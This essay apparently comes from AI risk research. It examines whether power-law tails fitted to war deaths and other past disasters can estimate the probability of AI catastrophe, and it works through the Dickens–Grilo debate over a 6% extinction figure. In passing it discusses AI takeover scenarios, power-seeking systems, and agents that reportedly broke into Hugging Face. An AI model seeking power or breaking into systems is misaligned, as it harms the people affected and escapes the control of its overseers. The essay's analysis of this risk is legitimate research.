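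There is much less reason to expect stability from AI. Developers replace their systems every few months, and users keep giving them new tasks. According to Trout and colleagues' indices, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. The data are noisy, but if the fall is real, a rate estimated from 2023 would already be badly out of date. There have been far too few deaths to tell whether severity also changed.

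### Whether the tail continues to civilization scale

*How bad could a war get* makes a reasonable case for taking the far tail of the distribution of war deaths seriously, since with modern weapons a war's death toll no longer has a limit short of human extinction.

Vasco Grilo, a blogger who has analysed several kinds of catastrophe, disagrees. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he fitted power laws to annual conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000, repeating the fit on smaller and smaller sets of the deadliest years. The fit to years when conflicts killed more than about 0.1% of humanity gave an annual extinction probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, while the fit to the 32 deadliest years gave 9 × 10^−12. He concludes that the tail bends sharply downwards and that analysts should give the most weight to its far end.

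The far end of the curve may reflect little more than the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which is the main reason the deadliest years in Grilo's data fall in the first half of the 17th century. Those years rank above the world wars only because Grilo adjusted the figures for missing records, which multiplied their death tolls by 11 or 12. He based the adjustment on estimates by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called his own figures "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Treating one long war as 31 separate years could easily make the end of the curve look steep.

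As with the combatant deaths since 1816, the results vary widely with the type of curve. Across the types Grilo tried, the middle 90% of the annual extinction probabilities ran from zero to 5%. He rejects the 5% because at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

The number of people an AI failure could kill depends on the kind of failure. A crash of one self-driving car can kill only a few people, a faulty update to a whole fleet might kill thousands, and a misaligned system that nobody could stop might kill everyone. A power law fitted to crash death tolls would give a probability for the last case, but that probability would not be based on how such a system might behave.

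### Whether exposure to AI can be counted

Reactor-years are a useful unit because each reactor is a separate machine with its own chance of failing. Analysts could measure exposure to AI in users, running copies or computing power. Measures of exposure work well enough for ordinary accidents, such as crashes per million kilometres for self-driving cars.

Treating copies of an AI model as independent risks is misleading when they share a fault. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure in a year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they all fail together or not at all, it is one in a million. The actual probability is probably between these two figures, but it can't be calculated from the number of copies alone.

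For an AI takeover, the relevant exposure may be the number of systems capable of one. That number is probably still zero, and if so, the rate of takeovers per capable system is undefined.

### Dickens and Grilo on a 6% chance of extinction

Michael Dickens and Vasco Grilo disagreed about how much a tail distribution fitted to past wars constrains estimates of AI risk. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) explains why Dickens prioritized AI risk more than before. In the comments, he put the chance that AI causes extinction at 30% and the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at perhaps 20%, stressing that both figures were off-the-cuff. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction in the next ten years.

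He then applied an exponent of 1.60, the average of the estimates for battle deaths collected in *How bad could a war get*. With α = 1.60, an event ten times as large is 10^−1.60, or 2.5%, as likely. Extinction kills ten times as many people as the loss of 10% of humanity, so the implied chance of losing at least 10% is

0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39, or 239%

Grilo called this impossibly high and thought it discredited the 6%. Dickens took it as a sign that AI outcomes don't follow a power law. In the scenario he considers most likely, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or nobody. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity within ten years at only around 1 in 1,000. He suggested this could happen, for example, if a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons and the AI attacked cities.

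The 239% comes from confusing the two exponents. *How bad could a war get* gives density exponents, as its remark that the mean is infinite for exponents below 2 confirms. Grilo's calculation requires the survival exponent, which is 0.60. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, also found exponents below 1 for wars in two databases. With α = 0.60, an event ten times as large is 25% as likely, and the implied chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 24%.

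Even 239% would have been absurdly high rather than logically contradictory, because the power law gives the ratio between expected numbers of events. The result would have meant an expected 2.4 or so such catastrophes in ten years, or a 91% chance of at least one.

The correction removes the apparent contradiction, but the power law still differs widely from Dickens's figures. Under the corrected power law, three-quarters of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity would leave survivors, compared with only about one in 60 on Dickens's figures.

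Grilo also argued that real tails fall faster than a power law at the top, because under a power law the probability drops by the same factor from 8 to 16 billion deaths as from 4 to 8 billion. If he is right, partial catastrophes are even more common relative to extinction, and a 6% chance of extinction would imply a more than 24% chance of a partial catastrophe. This supports his side if AI disasters follow the same curve as wars.

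Grilo also made a separate estimate of 0.004% for the chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100, which he extrapolated from forecasts of small AI catastrophes on the prediction site Metaculus. Dickens replied that even with 99% confidence in this model, other models would account for most of the combined estimate. If the remaining 1% goes to a model that gives 30%, the average is about 0.3%, or 75 times Grilo's figure. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the 0.3% comes from Dickens's off-the-cuff figure of 30%.

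Evidence about AI disasters short of extinction would help more than further data on wars, which wouldn't settle the question. If the power law with α = 0.60 held down to a million deaths, a 6% chance of extinction would imply about 13 AI disasters with at least a million deaths in the same decade. A series of disasters whose sizes roughly fit the power law would support Grilo's use of it, but would also be a reason to raise the extinction estimate. Years without such disasters would count against combining the power law with the 6% estimate, but not against Dickens, who expects deaths from AI disasters to be rare until superintelligent AI exists.

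It would also help to know whether AI systems that seek power act before they are strong enough to keep it. Weak systems that tried and failed would probably cause the limited disasters that a continuous tail requires. Outcomes would be all-or-nothing only if systems waited until they were strong enough, or if their failed attempts did little harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused a visible and limited failure, although they don't seem to have been trying to seize power.

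Even a successful AI takeover might leave most people alive. Freitas-Groff's reference classes suggest that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans now use, and he considers that kind of control much more likely than extinction. The choice between a power law and all-or-nothing deaths therefore leaves out important outcomes like these.

Dickens seems right that an exponent estimated from wars can't set an upper limit on the probability of an AI takeover unless takeovers grow the way wars do. Grilo is right that someone with a high estimate for extinction should also say how likely partial disasters are. But the all-or-nothing view is as consistent with a 0.006% chance of total catastrophe as with a 6% chance.

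### Four uses of a borrowed tail

The most ambitious use of data on past disasters is to make a point estimate, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI kills a tenth of humanity. This requires all four premises, and none of them is secure for the kinds of AI failure that could kill so many people. The estimate would mostly reflect the choice of reference class and tail exponent, so past disasters don't justify it.

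Past disasters might instead be used to set a lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe, on the assumption that AI is at least as dangerous as older technologies. This is reasonable only for harms that AI accidents can clearly cause, such as a few hundred deaths in an air crash. For other harms, the probability extrapolated from past disasters may already be too high, because the fitted distribution can assign a positive probability to accidents that are physically impossible. The bound also can't be applied to the total risk from all causes, since AI might prevent some famines or epidemics.

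Using the tail as a weak prior, then updating it on evidence about AI itself, is easier to defend. But a prior can strongly affect the result even when an analyst calls it weak. Freitas-Groff's range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Evidence ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't would raise the lower prior to 0.1% and the higher one to 67%. The evidence would have to be thousands of times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other before the choice of reference class stopped mattering much. This use is still defensible if the analyst shows results for several classes and doesn't present one of them as neutral.

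The last use of past disasters is to warn against inferring safety from a mild record. This use is the easiest to defend because it requires only that AI harm might have a heavy tail, not that we know the exact exponent or that AI disasters belong to the same class as past ones. Suppose 50 incidents have each killed at least one person and the tail exponent α is 0.60. There is a 99% chance that none of them killed a million people, even though such disasters are possible. The record would look much the same if they were impossible, so it is no reason for either reassurance or alarm.

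### What a quiet record says about a system not yet built

A record without disasters is evidence about the system that produced it. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that things that have lasted longer tend to have more time left, even if their risk of ending is constant or increasing, as long as we are uncertain how large that risk is. An AI model that has run for two years without serious harm is therefore probably safer than we could assume on its first day. A more capable model that nobody has built yet has no such record, and the existing model's record is relevant only to the extent that the two models are alike.

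Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a future system is of a dangerous kind. Let w be the probability that, if so, today's weaker systems would already have caused a disaster with at least a million deaths. If the future system is safe, assume they would not have caused one. No such disaster has happened, and Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability of danger as

0.1 × (1 − w) / (1 − 0.1 × w)

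| Chance of an earlier disaster if the future system is dangerous (w) | Probability of danger after a quiet record |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If w is 5%, the absence of an earlier disaster lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe only from 10% to 9.5%. It would halve the probability only if an earlier disaster had been more likely than not.

Some philosophers argue that a record without catastrophes is even weaker evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this doesn't bias estimates of catastrophic risk. The dispute doesn't matter here, because a disaster that killed a million people would have left billions alive to record it.

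The value of w depends on the same question that divides Dickens and Grilo. If AI disasters of all sizes follow one power law, and today's systems already lie on it, a high risk of extinction would make earlier disasters with a million deaths almost certain, so their absence would be strong evidence against a high risk. But if a system does serious harm only when it is powerful enough to defeat humanity, w is close to zero, and even a long record without disasters would hardly change the estimate.
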